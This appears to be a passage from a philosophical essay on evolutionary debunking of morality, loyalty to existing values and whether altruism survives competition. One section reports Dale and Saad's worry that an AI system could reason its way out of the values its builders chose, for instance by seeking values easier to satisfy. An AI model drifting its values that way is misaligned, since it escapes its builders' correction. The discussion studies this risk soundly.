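Sharon Street's *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value* (2006) turned this reasoning against moral realism. People almost everywhere think that they should return favours, that they owe more to their own children than to strangers, and that altruists deserve admiration. Creatures who saw altruism as a reason to punish someone would probably have left few descendants. Street thought selection shaped simple tendencies rather than finished moral judgments, and that language, culture and reflection built on these tendencies. One example is a chimpanzee's apparent sense that a companion who grooms it should get help in return. To make the same point Darwin had made with hive bees, she imagined humans who had evolved as lions did. The men might feel called upon to kill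 other men's infants, and the mothers might not hold it against them.

Moral realists, who believe that some moral truths don't depend on anyone's attitudes, have to explain how natural selection relates to those truths. If there is no relation, trusting our evolved values is like setting out for Bermuda and letting the wind and tides determine the boat's course. The boat might arrive, but only by luck. Since there are far more possible values than true ones, most of ours would probably be wrong.

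The realist may answer that people can correct their values by reflecting on them. Street replied that reflection always tests some evaluative judgments against others. Lewis and Singer had described moral reform in much the same way, and had thought it could lead to improvement. But if selection distorted all the judgments people started with, they are checking unreliable judgments against one another, and may end up with a set that is consistent but still false.

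The realist can say instead that selection favoured ancestors who perceived moral truths. The philosopher Derek Parfit suggested to Street that selection might have given humans their ability to respond to reasons, as it gave cheetahs their speed. Street treated this as a scientific hypothesis and compared it with a simpler one. Ancestors who judged that they should care for their children tended to do so, and so more of their children survived. This explains why the judgment is common without assuming that it is true.

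Noticing a fire helped our ancestors because fire burns, but it is much harder to see how perceiving a moral truth could have helped them if such truths have no effects. The simpler hypothesis also explains why people tend to treat outsiders worse than members of their own group. A realist who thinks this tendency is mistaken can hardly say that people acquired it by perceiving a truth.

Some realists answer that moral facts do have effects. Sterelny and Fraser identify them with facts about cooperation and what supports or undermines it, and a person who understood those facts would manage social life better. They claim to vindicate moral thinking only partly, because selection for accuracy is one of several influences on it. Their account seems to support some inherited values better than others. Keeping bargains clearly sustains cooperation, but the valley's indifferent families also keep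 bargains when it benefits them. Helping a stranger who will never return the favour less obviously sustains cooperation.

Others accept that moral truth did not influence selection but deny that our moral beliefs could then be accurate only by luck. Knut Skarsaune argued that if pain is bad, creatures that evolved to think so have a true belief, whatever selection was responding to. This assumes that pain is bad, which the debunker has put in doubt. Defenders of the approach reply that nobody can show eyesight to be reliable either without trusting something they have seen. *Reason monolithism* (2023) argues that T. M. Scanlon's realism avoids the original dilemma in a different way, since it doesn't need selection to have tracked anything, but faces another version of it.

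### Giving up realism, or giving up moral belief

Street rejected realism because, together with evolution, it seemed to imply that most of our evaluative judgments are wrong, which she thought far-fetched. She did not conclude that people should abandon morality. On the antirealist view she preferred, what is valuable depends on the attitudes of those who value things. In one version, a person has a reason to do something if they would still think so after testing all their evaluative judgments against one another and against the facts. Breaking a leg is bad because creatures like us came to regard it as bad and still do after thinking it over. On this view, selection's influence on our values is no threat, because it only helped supply the attitudes that give rise to value.

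On this view, people can still be wrong about morality. A man who thinks outsiders matter less is mistaken if his other values would lead him, on reflection, to give up that belief. Moral argument can therefore go on much as before.

Joyce's *The Evolution of Morality* (2006) reached a more sceptical conclusion from similar premises. As Kahane reports, Joyce argued that the natural history of the moral sense "nowhere presupposes that the beliefs in question are true", so we have no grounds for holding or rejecting those beliefs. He could not adopt Street's solution, because he thought that moral statements are by their meaning about requirements that bind people whatever they want. But he thought people's desires could still give them reasons for action, including perhaps a reason to keep morality as a useful fiction, which they would follow in speech and conduct without believing it.

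Kahane noticed that the fiction is an option only if the debunking is limited to moral beliefs. If it undermines every belief about what anyone has reason to do, it also undermines the belief that we have reason to keep useful fictions. If it is limited to morality, the founders can take Joyce's position. They could admit that they don't know whether their kindness is morally required, and still want injured strangers to get help. They would have more trouble recommending the fiction to the indifferent families, who don't share that desire.

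### Whether selection explains selfishness better than benevolence

Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Singer argued in *The Objectivity of Ethics and the Unity of Practical Reason* (2012) that debunking could support altruism. Sidgwick had found it as reasonable to pursue one's own greatest good as to treat everyone's good as equally important, and saw no rational way to choose when these conflict. De Lazari-Radek and Singer thought that evolution offered a way to choose. They expected selection to favour people who put themselves and their families first, so it can explain why putting them first seems right. They did not expect it to favour impartial concern for strangers, which usually leaves the helper with fewer offspring. They concluded that people must have arrived at impartial benevolence through reason, a general ability useful enough to have evolved for other purposes.

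If they are right, the widest form of altruism is better justified than the indifferent families' outlook. The philosopher Roger Crisp objected that selection would favour concern for oneself and one's relatives, as Hamilton's rule predicts, rather than pure selfishness or pure benevolence. An egoist who let his children starve would be unlikely to pass on his genes. In *Doing Our Best for Hedonistic Utilitarianism* (2016), Singer and de Lazari-Radek accepted this but argued that pure selfishness is closer than pure benevolence to what selection favours, because looking after oneself normally helps one to reproduce, while sacrificing for strangers seldom does. They described their case as persuasive but not decisive.

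Kahane (2014) raised a more damaging objection in *Evolution and Impartiality*. The principle of impartial benevolence requires people to count everyone's good equally, but does not specify what anyone's good consists of. Applying it requires a further belief, such as that suffering is bad, and hardly any evaluative belief has a more obvious evolutionary explanation. Animals that enjoyed injury would leave few offspring. So if an evolutionary origin discredits the belief that parents may favour their own children, it also discredits the belief that suffering is bad, without which impartial benevolence gives no reason to relieve suffering.

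De Lazari-Radek and Singer had partly foreseen this, saying that if evolution debunks every theory of well-being, the debunking gives no theory an advantage over the others. Kahane compared this to members of a cult who disagree about what makes their leader great, and then discover that someone brainwashed them all into thinking him great. The members should conclude that they have no reason to think him great at all, rather than go back to their disagreement.

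If a utilitarian defends the belief that suffering is bad because it still seems true after careful reflection, many parents would say the same about their duties to their children. A utilitarian might instead give up realism. Evolution would then no longer threaten the belief that suffering is bad, but it would no longer count against favouring one's family either. The beliefs about well-being that are hardest to trace to selection are odd ones, such as the belief that the good life is celibate communion with God, and Kahane doubted that Singer would want a utilitarianism based on those. I think this objection succeeds, and it applies to anyone who hopes to use evolution to discredit some values but not others.

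The claim that impartial benevolence escapes evolutionary debunking is also doubtful. Kahane imagined a man who spends all his time counting the blades of grass in his own backyard. A critic tells him that his backyard is nothing special, and that if he counts any grass he should count all the grass in the world. But if counting grass is pointless, it doesn't help to count more of it. Similarly, if people's concern for their relatives is unjustified, reasoning that extends this concern to everyone starts from something unjustified.

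Impartial benevolence combines two judgments: that another person's suffering is a reason to help, and that it makes no difference whose suffering it is. Reason may well supply the second, but the first looks much more like evolved sympathy, since the indifferent families can be as clever as the founders and never make that judgment. Even the wider concern may be a by-product of selection, as in the history FitzPatrick considered, and by-products are no better guides to moral truth than adaptations.

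A defence of benevolence is more promising if it leaves evolution out. Crisp once defended a view close to Sidgwick's, on which self-interest and benevolence are both rational. Crisp (2025), in a paper also called *The objectivity of ethics and the unity of practical reason*, now doubts the self-interested part. He imagines one planet whose inhabitants sacrifice value for no reason and another whose inhabitants give no extra weight to their own good, and the rationality of the first group seems to him more doubtful. He also suspects that egoism depends on a self that persists through time, which may not exist. Neither consideration depends on which principle helped anyone's ancestors to reproduce. But the comparison may not persuade an egoist, who can condemn pointless waste and still ask why other people's losses should count as his own.

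### Successors have evolutionary histories too

In the valley, the view that strangers are no concern of ours spread because couples who held it raised more children, and it would have spread the same way if it were false. If selection discredits the founders' values, it also discredits their successors' values. Nobody can argue from evolution alone that the indifferent families see more clearly because they have lost an inherited sentiment, or that the founders' sentiment is sounder because it is older.

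This also holds for values that come from design or upbringing. Street observed that her dilemma arises for any cause, evolutionary or not, that shaped most of our values, if the best explanation of how it did so does not involve moral truth.

An amoral successor would have no moral beliefs to debunk, but that is not clearly an advantage. An unjustified belief can be true, so a mind without moral beliefs may be missing something important. Anyone who says that it is better to have no unjustified beliefs is also making a value judgment. As Kahane put it, "If nothing matters then it doesn't matter that nothing matters," so a sceptic about all values has no more reason to welcome the replacement of altruism than to resist it.

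The founders can still say that the loss of altruism would be bad, but what they mean depends on whether they are realists. A realist founder means that it is bad if the stranger lies in the road without help, whatever anyone in the valley later thinks. On this view, descendants who see nothing wrong are mistaken, as they would be if they misjudged the distance to the next town. If the realist also believes that kindness has final value, its disappearance is bad even when paid ambulance crews rescue every stranger. Realism gives the founders' complaint great authority, but they have to explain how they know it is true. They must also accept that they could be the ones who are mistaken, since moral truths independent of everyone's attitudes might support the successors' values.

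An antirealist founder cannot say that descendants who lose altruistic values are making a mistake. Street describes two communities that use the word "good" for different things, each guided by its own attitudes. When they seem to disagree, they are talking past each other, so neither can properly accuse the other of error. On this view, the loss is bad by the standards the founders would keep on reflection, but not by those their descendants would keep.

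This is less relative than it may sound, because the founders want strangers to get help twelve centuries from now, not merely to avoid distress while they are alive themselves. By their standards, it will still be bad if strangers go without help then, even when nobody shares those standards anymore. The stranger's pain will also still be bad on Street's account, which holds that pain is bad at least partly because the one who feels it wants it to stop. The stranger will want that whether or not passers-by are kind. But losing altruism removes the attitude that gave other people a reason to stop and help.

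The two readings differ less in their implications for what to do now than philosophers' arguments about them suggest. Under either reading, the founders have a reason to act and may find on reflection that they misunderstood what they cared about. They might discover, for instance, that they wanted strangers to recover and had no separate wish for people to be kind, in which case a reliable hospital would satisfy them. Debunking doesn't settle whether they should also be loyal to a value simply because it already exists.

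### Choosing values for artificial minds

The valley's founders can only influence what their descendants value, but people who build artificial intelligence may have to choose a successor's values directly, as Lewis's Conditioners did. Dale and Saad point out that this task, often called alignment, has a moral part, deciding which values a powerful system should act on, and a technical part, making it act on them. They argue that debunking arguments bear on both parts even if every such argument is unsound. The arguments may still be good enough to reduce how confident the builders should be, and a system might accept one that its builders had rejected.

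Many proposals would have such systems follow human preferences, but people may want to correct their preferences when they learn where these came from. Debunking could also affect whose preferences a system should consider. If people are biased against digital minds only because their ancestors never had such minds as partners, that bias is a poor reason to leave digital minds out.

Antirealism does not fully protect values from debunking either. Suppose that moral truth is whatever people would accept after full reflection, and that a woman believes it is always wrong to waste food. Dale and Saad note that if learning certain facts about evolution would lead her to drop the belief on reflection, evidence for those facts is evidence against the belief. Kahane had said that debunking seems to presuppose objective moral truth. This example shows that evolutionary history can sometimes count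 against a value without that presupposition, but only because the person's own standards give that history weight.

A system's values could also change after its builders had chosen them well. The builders might train it to reject prejudice against other species on the ground that such prejudice comes from tribal feeling. The system might then apply the same reasoning to loyalty towards friends and family. Or it might look for debunking arguments that would leave it with values that are easier to satisfy. Dale and Saad doubt that builders could prevent this by keeping the arguments from it, since a capable system could work them out. It might also distrust its own values because it would know that they were shaped by humans, who are neither fully rational nor free of evolved biases.

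They advise preferring systems that change their values too little over systems that change them too much, because responding wrongly to a debunking argument could make a safe system dangerous, while responding correctly won't make a dangerous one safe. They propose a parliament of artificial minds with different outlooks, which could act only when most or all of its members agreed. As a trial, they suggest setting up three copies of the language model GPT-4 as a utilitarian, a believer in strict moral duties and a defender of common-sense morality. Researchers would show them invented evidence that people came to believe early death is bad for reasons unconnected to moral truth. The three would then vote on whether to kill a person in return for a slightly larger budget, and a single vote against would prevent the killing. The person would be imaginary, but the models would not know this.

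Dale and Saad give no results for this trial. Copies of one model might all be persuaded by the same bad argument, whatever parts they were playing, and Dale and Saad acknowledge the risk of groupthink and collusion. They also admit that a parliament inclined to do nothing would drive badly on a highway. Their preference for caution depends on people being able to correct a system later. If they can't, a system that rarely changes its values will keep the ones it was given, whether kind or indifferent.

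## Whether existing values deserve loyalty, 2006 to 2019

The valley's founders may want to keep their kindness partly because it already exists and is theirs. Sidgwick would have given these facts no weight, since neither makes anyone happier. The Marxist political philosopher G. A. Cohen thought they should count. In *Rescuing conservatism*, Cohen (2011) defended "a bias in favour of retaining what is of value", even when something of greater value could replace it. This view, *conservatism about value*, is unrelated to party politics, and Cohen held that justice always overrides it.

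If Cohen is right, the founders need only show that their way of life is good and that whatever would replace it isn't much better.

### Loyalty to a thing and not only to its value

Cohen imagined someone who happily destroys a fine statue because that is the only way to make a slightly finer one. This person cares about beauty but values the statue only as a container for it. Cohen thought that if a thing is worth having for its own sake, people should care about that particular thing, not only about how much value the world contains.

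Bader (2013), in *Finding Oneself in the Other*, a review of the book that reprints Cohen's essay, gives the condition for replacing an existing thing x with a better thing y:

y − x > Δ(x)

Here x and y are the values of the two things, and Δ(x) is the extra weight x has because it exists. Suppose the valley's households take turns sitting up with anyone who is ill, a custom worth 100, counting everything good about it. A doctor offers trained night nurses, worth 104, but only if the households stop. Someone who wants as much value as possible accepts and gains 4. If the existing custom has an extra weight of 10, Cohen refuses, because 4 is less than 10. He would accept nurses worth 115, but would still think the valley should regret what it lost. Cohen never said how to work out the extra weight, so the numbers only illustrate the structure.

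Cohen had two other reasons for the bias. First, people value some things because of their personal connection to them. *Cohen's Conservatism and Human Enhancement* (Pugh, Kahane and Savulescu, 2013) gives the example of a bride who keeps her wedding dress although she could buy a finer one. Second, Cohen thought that people should accept some things as given, and he found the wish to control everything repugnant.

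Bader saw a difficulty with Cohen's rule. Once the nurses are at work, their arrangement also exists and should get the same extra weight. Suppose the valley could have either nurses worth 108 or a hospital worth 115. The rule favours keeping the custom over hiring the nurses, but favours the hospital over both. If the valley hires the nurses by mistake, they count for 118 with the extra weight, and the rule favours keeping them over the hospital.

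Suppose the indifferent families' way of life is worth 95. The founders would have no reason to exchange kindness for it, but once it had displaced kindness it would count for 105, and Cohen's bias would then count against bringing kindness back. Nebel (2021), in *Conservatisms about the Valuable*, makes a similar objection using the example of All Souls, Cohen's Oxford college. If the college turned itself into a Christian rock label and could still reverse the change, a conservative should surely want to reverse it, but Cohen's principle gives a reason only to keep what exists now.

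Quigley (2024), in *Conservatism and Justified Attachment*, avoids this result by grounding the bias in people's attachments to things, which outlast those things and fade slowly. He argues that some readiness to form attachments is justified because people who always look for something better are seldom content. On this account, the generation that lost kindness would have a reason to restore it, but someone born forty generations later who had only read about it would have much less reason to do so.

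A consequentialist may not need Cohen's principle. *Value Conservatism and its Challenge to Consequentialism* (2021) points out that many of Cohen's cases can be explained by counting historical significance as a source of final value. The founders' kindness would then be worth more because of its history, much as the grandmother's ring was. The founders could include this added value in the 100 and still choose the larger total. But the indifferent families' way of life would also have a long history after 1,200 years.

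### Whether the argument covers motives

Cohen wrote mostly about objects and institutions. In *Status Quo Bias, Rationality, and Conservatism about Value*, Nebel (2015) reads the principle broadly enough to cover practices and traditions, so the valley's custom of taking in orphans qualifies. The principle is harder to apply to motives. Each founder's sympathy exists now, but it will end when the founder dies, whatever anyone does. The founders want to know whether people not yet born should have sympathy too, and nobody destroys an existing thing when a child grows up without sympathy.

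Pugh and colleagues noticed the same problem with human nature. Particular people exist, but it is unclear whether "humanity" is a further thing that someone could preserve. A conservative could answer that we can be loyal to a kind of thing rather than to its instances. Nebel gives the example of people who lose the capacity for sexual pleasure but become better able to enjoy intellectual pleasure. They might reasonably regret the loss even if they felt better overall, although none of them wanted to preserve any particular sensation. Similarly, the founders can want there always to be people who stop to help strangers, without needing any particular person's sympathy to last forever.

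Cohen applied his argument to human traits, but he did not single out altruism. Pugh and colleagues report that he considered a genetic change that would eliminate envy, and said he would not want to remove all of our bad features, because they belong to the "package" that makes human beings the creatures we cherish. His argument also gives people some reason to keep their contempt for outsiders, which they may have inherited along with their sympathy. Anyone who wants to keep only the sympathy must first judge that it is good and the contempt is bad.

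Loyalty doesn't require things to stay as they are. Cohen wanted All Souls to remain what it was, and Pugh and colleagues observe that it has acquired plumbing and electricity without becoming a different college. A concern for neighbours that grows to include strangers, as in Singer's account, is plausibly still the same concern. Pugh and colleagues add that conserving something may take intervention, such as a drug that helps a couple stay in love. If selection is making people in the valley less kind, a conservative may have a reason to support subsidies like those Bostrom proposed.

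### Scheffler on valuing and on those who come after us

The American philosopher Samuel Scheffler looked for the source of loyalty in people's attitudes. Someone can believe that Byzantine mosaics are valuable without valuing them. Valuing something, in Scheffler's sense, also means being attached to it, being distressed if it is harmed, and seeing reasons to look after it. People can't be attached in this way to friends they haven't met or novels that nobody has written. Anyone who values anything will therefore favour some things that already exist, and Scheffler saw nothing irrational in this, because he couldn't see what the alternative would be.

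In *Death and the Afterlife* (2013), he argued that much of what people value also depends on what happens after they die. He asked readers to imagine that they will live a normal lifespan, but an asteroid will destroy the Earth thirty days after their death. Most people would be horrified, although their own lives would be no shorter. They might simply be grieving for younger friends and relatives who would die early. To exclude this explanation, Scheffler used the situation in P. D. James's novel *The Children of Men*, where humans have become infertile, so everyone alive can live out their life but nobody will come after them.

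Scheffler thought people would still lose heart. A researcher working on a cancer treatment that was decades away would have little reason to continue, and Scheffler suspected that even reading and music might come to seem less worthwhile. He concluded that in some ways the existence of future strangers matters more to us than our own survival. We carry on with our work knowing that everyone now alive will die, but we might not if we knew that nobody would live after us.

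This is partly a prediction about psychology, and some people might happily go on playing the piano. The case of the cancer researcher is stronger, because the purpose of the work lies in the future. But in both of Scheffler's scenarios there are no successors, whereas the valley's founders will have plenty of healthy successors who don't share their values. A doctor who works only for the money can finish the cancer research, but a founder who has spent forty years teaching children to notice when a neighbour is in trouble needs successors who care about noticing. Scheffler's argument gives people a reason to regret the loss of altruism only so far as their own activities depend on their successors being altruistic.

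Scheffler's *Why Worry about Future Generations?* (2018) gives four kinds of reason to care about future generations. People love humanity, have an interest in keeping their own activities worthwhile, want what they value to last, and stand in a kind of reciprocal relation with later generations. Scheffler thought these reasons did not depend on a theory that ranks possible populations from best to worst. He also expected later people to invent new ways of living, so he was not asking for copies of ourselves. The philosopher Hilary Greaves objected that much of this describes what people already care about and doesn't show that they should care about it. Scheffler would probably answer that people have to start from what they care about.

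A more serious problem for the founders is that such reasons depend on someone being attached to the value. After 96 generations, only one person in a hundred in the valley might still have Scheffler's reason to preserve kindness.

Nebel proposed an account that doesn't depend on attachment. On his view, we have reason to preserve things that matter for their own sake when preserving them is good for them. This clearly covers people, and he is inclined to include ecosystems and works of art, but it probably doesn't cover motives. The loss of sympathy could be bad for people who need help, or for people who once enjoyed giving it, but it is hard to see how it could be bad for sympathy itself.

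### The reversal test

People may simply prefer whatever they are used to. Bostrom and Ord (2006), in *The Reversal Test*, describe a survey of two groups of Californian electricity customers, one with much more reliable service than the other. Researchers offered both groups the same six combinations of price and reliability. In the group with reliable service, 60.2 per cent chose what they already had, and 5.7 per cent chose the cheaper, less reliable service the other group had. In the other group, 58.3 per cent chose to keep their unreliable service, and 5.8 per cent chose the reliable one. If attitudes to kindness work the same way, each generation will think the amount of kindness it grew up with is about right.

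Bostrom and Ord used "status quo bias" for an irrational preference for the existing state of affairs. To detect it, they proposed asking people who object to changing a quantity in one direction whether a change in the other direction would be good. Anyone who objects to both must explain why the present amount is better than a little more or a little less. Few of the possible amounts are likely to be the best, so it would be a surprising coincidence if the present one were. Their main example was human intelligence. Many people oppose raising it with safe genetic technology, but hardly anyone wants to lower it.

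Suppose the valley's households give away a tenth of their harvest, and the founders would be sorry if their grandchildren gave only a twentieth. Someone asks the founders whether they would like their grandchildren to give a fifth. Founders who say yes think more generosity would be better, so they are not biased towards the status quo, and their objection to a decline stands. Founders who say no need a reason for preferring a tenth.

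The founders might reply that evolution has already found the right level, but what spreads genes need not be good for people, and Bostrom and Ord add that people now live in conditions very different from those in which they evolved. The founders might also say that changing their habits would be hard, but they would have to do it only once, while the benefits could last. They could call the change risky, but it may turn out better than expected as well as worse. They would pass the test if they answered that families who gave away a fifth could not feed their own children, though that reason has nothing to do with loyalty.

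Bostrom and Ord also devised a double reversal test, which takes account of such costs and risks. In their example, a chemical leaks into the water supply and slightly damages everyone's intelligence. Scientists cannot remove it, so they give people a gene therapy that permanently raises intelligence by the same amount. Years later the chemical starts to disappear, which will soon leave people more intelligent than before the leak. It would be absurd to poison the water again to prevent this. And if the higher intelligence is welcome now, the therapy would have been a good idea even without the leak.

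The same story works with sympathy. If the founders would not poison the water to lower their sympathy back to its old level, they have no obvious objection to the consequences of raising it in the first place. The test is therefore a problem mainly for people who want to keep altruism exactly as selection left it, and it does little to support those who would let it disappear.

### Nebel's defence of favouring what exists

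Nebel argued that preferring the status quo can be fully rational. Many economists assume that a preference is irrational only if it is uninformed, inconsistent or arbitrary. People often prefer what they have even when they know all the relevant facts. And this preference is not arbitrary merely because it depends on what exists now, any more than caring about one's own future is arbitrary because it depends on who one is.

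Nebel's positive case uses Cohen's principle. In the Book of Job, God lets Satan kill Job's children, and Job later has ten more. A father who thought this made up for the loss would have misunderstood what it is to have children. Nebel thinks the right attitude to other valuable things is similar in some respects. If so, losing something good is worse than failing to gain something equally good, and a person who rejects change in both directions may have a reason that Bostrom and Ord overlooked. The founders could say that giving either a twentieth or a fifth would damage a way of life they have reason to preserve.

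Nebel called this only a partial rescue, since the benefits of a change may be greater than the loss. The principle also applies only if the existing thing is valuable. Nebel imagined a genie who offers to switch Britain to driving on the right, without accidents or expense. Most people would see no reason to refuse merely because Britain drives on the left now. Loyalty can therefore add weight to kindness only if people have already established that kindness is worth having for its own sake. Nebel also warned that people may use the principle as a rationalisation, especially when the status quo includes injustice, which he thought mattered more than preservation in most cases.

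### Deciding for people whose values will differ

The indifferent families' descendants could use Nebel's argument too, if their way of life has some value. People who expect such a change must decide whether to follow their present values or the later ones. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the British philosopher Derek Parfit described a young Russian nobleman who will inherit large estates in several years. He is a socialist and intends to give the land to the peasants, but he knows that his ideals may fade. He therefore signs a document that will give the land away automatically, which he can revoke only with his wife's consent. He asks her to promise never to consent, even if he begs her to, and tells her that if he loses his ideals, she should regard the man who asks as someone else.

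If the older man asks, his wife has a difficult choice. Normally the person who received a promise can release the person who made it. But Parfit suggested that she might feel she had made the promise to the young man, and that only he could release her. The older man could reply that he is her husband, that young men are often wrong, and that he has thought about it for twenty years.

The philosopher Richard Pettigrew considered how people should make choices that may change their values. *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2021), his article for Open for Debate, summarises his 2019 book of the same title. For example, a person who doesn't much want children may expect to be devoted to a child once it arrives. Pettigrew proposed that this person treat their past, present and future selves as a group and give weight to what each one values. Future selves count because they will live with the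 decision, and past selves may count because they made sacrifices. He allowed the present self to give its own values somewhat more weight but thought no exact weights were required.

Those weights can decide the outcome. Suppose the founders are considering a permanent law requiring everyone to help the injured. They rate having the law at 10 and not having it at 0, while each later generation will rate these options at 2 and 6. If every generation counts equally, the law wins by 14 to 12 when the founders consider two later generations, but loses by 18 to 16 when they consider three. If the founders count double, the law loses once they consider six. Over a long enough period, almost any fixed set of weights lets later generations' ratings outweigh the founders'.

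The founders' decision may also affect what their descendants value. Children who grow up under the law might come to approve of it, just as Pettigrew's reluctant parent might come to love the child. So the founders can't decide which future people to bring about by deferring to future people's values.

The peasants also have a claim to the land, and they would be better off with it whether the nobleman's younger or middle-aged self is more authentic. Choosing between those selves therefore doesn't settle what should happen to the land. The injured stranger in the valley is in the same position. A method that weighs only the founders' values against their descendants' gives the stranger's interests no weight unless somebody in one of those generations cares what happens to strangers.

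### Whether an altruist should want altruism to survive

Altruism raises a difficulty that doesn't arise for statues or colleges. An altruist wants other people to do well, which is not the same as wanting there to be altruists. If others would do better in a world without altruism, it seems an altruist should be willing to let it disappear.

Suppose kind passers-by would save 90 of every 100 people who collapse in the road, and indifferent ambulance crews would save 99. A founder who cares only about the people in the road should choose the crews, even if the valley can pay for them only by adopting a way of life in which kindness dies out. Similarly, a doctor who wants to end a disease doesn't object that its specialists will have no patients. Refusing the crews so that neighbours could go on being kind would be perverse, because people would suffer in order to preserve the motive for helping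 them.

The inference is sound for someone who only wants others to do well, but it depends on what doing well includes. If part of a good life is being loved by people who care about you for your own sake, the crews can't provide everything that kindness did. A man dying in a well-run hospital may get excellent treatment and still be worse off because nobody cares that he is dying. If that is right, people would always lose something if altruism disappeared completely, though better medicine might make up for it.

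The comparison also has to include later generations. Suppose there is a 1 per cent chance in each generation that the indifferent majority will abolish the ambulance service, and nobody will restore it. The expected number of people saved falls below 90 in every 100 after ten generations, and to about 61 after 48. If the founders could have kept kindness at its original level, it would save more people in expectation from the tenth generation onwards. An altruist therefore has an instrumental reason to want successors who would notice and mind if an institution stopped helping people.

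"Others would fare better" is also ambiguous. It can mean that existing people will have better lives, or that different people with better lives will replace them. A mother who wants her children to do well need not want happier children in their place, as Job's case shows. Someone who cares about particular people can accept a change that benefits them and reject one that replaces them, whether the replacements are human or artificial.

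Finally, most altruists want more than one thing. A founder can want strangers to recover and also be loyal to a way of life in which people stop to help them. Altruism limits how much the founder can ask others to give up for that loyalty, even though the loyalty doesn't come from altruism. Loyalty could reasonably decide the matter if strangers would do about as well either way, but it could not justify leaving nine more people in every hundred to die in the road.

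## Whether altruistic values would lose the competition, 2012 to 2026

Kindness needs defending only if it would otherwise become rarer. In the valley it does, because kind couples raise fewer children. Similarly, Hanson's colonists and Bostrom's fitness-maximisers win because they spend only on growth. In 2012 the researcher Carl Shulman questioned whether people who want something better than growth have to grow more slowly.

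### Growing first and giving later

Shulman imagined two civilisations that start to settle an empty universe at about the same time. The Eudaimonians want to fill it with people who lead rich and happy lives, while the Locusts only want to spread as fast as possible. The Eudaimonians could spread as fast as the Locusts until they reached the most distant galaxies within range, and build good societies afterwards. They would lose the race if they instead stopped at every star to build one.

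This plan would barely slow the Eudaimonians. A probe that can found a colony must already carry an artificial mind, star charts and a huge store of technical knowledge, so an instruction to create good lives later adds almost nothing to the load. Shulman guessed that it might slow travel by a trillionth. At that rate, the Eudaimonians would be a hundredth of a light year behind when the Locusts had gone 10 billion light years, and ordinary accidents would matter far more. Even this gap would eventually decide the race in an infinite universe, but in ours the expansion of space puts galaxies more than a few billion light years away out of reach, so the race would end before the gap mattered.

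Hanson agreed that this could work for colonists with enough foresight and self-control to compete as hard as everyone else and stop only when they were too far behind the front to influence it. Another reader feared that copying errors would produce probes that never switched from competing to doing good, and that colonists might have to spend all of a settled star's resources on defence. Shulman expected error-correcting codes to prevent most copying mistakes. Defence is the harder problem, and people were still debating it in 2025.

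Paul Christiano's *Why might the future be good?* (2013) applied the same reasoning to wealth, families and politics. Christiano, a computer scientist, wrote that "what natural selection selects for is patience", and denied that evolution favours self-interest as such. He argued that anyone who cares about the distant future, for whatever reason, has reason to survive, gather resources and stop rivals from taking everything. Someone who wants a universe of happy people and someone who wants a universe of copies of himself will therefore behave alike for a long time, while people who would rather use their resources now will fall behind.

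Suppose patient altruists own 1 per cent of a country's wealth, which grows by 3 per cent a year, while everyone else's grows by 2 per cent. The others start with 99 times as much, so the two groups draw level after t years, where

(1.03 / 1.02)^t = 99

This gives a t of about 471 years. After another 471 years, the altruists own 99 per cent. The arithmetic is the same as in the valley, where the indifferent families take over, except that here the altruists have the advantage.

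However, the altruists win by giving nothing away. If they gave 1 per cent of their wealth to strangers each year, their wealth would grow by slightly less than 2 per cent a year and they would never catch up. For almost five centuries, they have to refuse to help strangers whenever helping would reduce their wealth. A person could do this out of concern for the far larger number of strangers still to come, but the sympathy Darwin described responds to whoever is suffering nearby. Christiano's argument therefore gives some hope for planned, long-range benevolence, but much less for inherited altruism, which moves people to help now.

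Christiano expected the future to be much more altruistic than the present. If wishes about the near term lose their influence, wishes about the distant future will remain, and he thought these were mostly kind. People seem more public-spirited when they think about the distant future, and few want a large share of civilisation's resources for themselves. He guessed that a future shaped by a mixture of everyone's long-term wishes would be perhaps ten times worse, by his own standards, than one shaped by his alone, but probably not a thousand times worse. He admitted that he was judging mainly from academics and intellectuals.

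He also thought that altruists would create most of the value in the world even if they controlled only 1 per cent of its resources, because self-interested people have little reason to create large numbers of happy people. Like Bostrom, he assumed that more good lives are better than fewer.

### Whether patient people can keep their values

Christiano gave two reasons why patient altruists don't already own everything, even if selection favours patience. First, animals, including people, rarely plan backwards from a distant outcome. Second, people can extend their influence only through others who don't quite share their values. Children form their own values, and a growing foundation has to hire staff, who gradually pull it back towards the values of the general population. He expected this to change if people built machines that could plan far ahead and choose their successors' values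 exactly.

The change would have to be nearly complete. If 1 per cent of the patient altruists' wealth passes each year to people who don't share their aims, it slows their growth as much as giving that money away would, and their share shrinks towards nothing. That is a loss of about 22 per cent over a 25-year generation, which would happen if roughly one heir in five didn't share the altruists' aims. If the loss is 0.5 per cent a year, the altruists' share rises at first but levels off at just under half. Heirs' aims can also drift less obviously, since someone who has saved for decades on behalf of future strangers may come to love the fortune itself.

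Readers raised several such worries under Christiano's post. One doubted that people would build value-preserving machines before values had changed much, since many designers prefer messier systems. The same reader suspected that any machine reliable enough to keep its values would be too inefficient to survive against less careful rivals. Christiano replied that he expected people to manage the transition, putting the probability above 50 per cent but below 90. He thought a competitor that could not reason about the future would be weak in the long run, unless it won an irreversible victory, such as by killing everyone else. That exception is large, and the reply does not fully answer the worry, because a rival might plan very well without caring what its successors valued, as long as they were powerful. It would then avoid the work of checking their values.

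Crawford (2024) criticized Christiano's argument more fully in *Should we expect the future to be good?*, published by the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group concerned with suffering on a vast scale. Crawford identified three premises in the argument and rejected all of them: that the people who care most about the future will influence it most, that their values are close to Christiano's own, and that a future controlled by such people will be good.

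Against the claim about values, he pointed out that Nazis, Maoists and religious fanatics also care intensely about the future. He modelled the spread of values with the replicator equation, which biologists use for competing strategies. A group's share grows when the group spreads faster than the population's average, and shrinks when it spreads more slowly. In his example, altruists who care about the long term start at 1 per cent and spread at a rate of 1.5. Fanatics start at 0.2 per cent and spread at 1.8, and everyone else spreads at 1. His numbers give these shares:

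| Time step | Altruists | Fanatics | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 0.2% | 98.8% |
| 5 | 10% | 9% | 81% |
| 10 | 18% | 71% | 12% |
| 15 | 5% | 94% | 0.3% |

The altruists peak at just over 20 per cent, between the eighth and ninth steps. They seem to be winning for a while only because they are gaining on people who don't care about the future.

Crawford noted that fanaticism spreads fastest in times of fear and crisis, and he didn't claim that any fanatical movement would keep such a lead forever. In another of his examples, altruists start at 5 per cent and always spread at a rate of 1.5, while ten fanatical groups take turns spreading at 2 and spread at 0.8 the rest of the time. The altruists eventually outnumber the fanatics, even though some fanatical group is spreading faster than they are at every step. He concluded that nobody has a principled way to estimate these rates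 over centuries.

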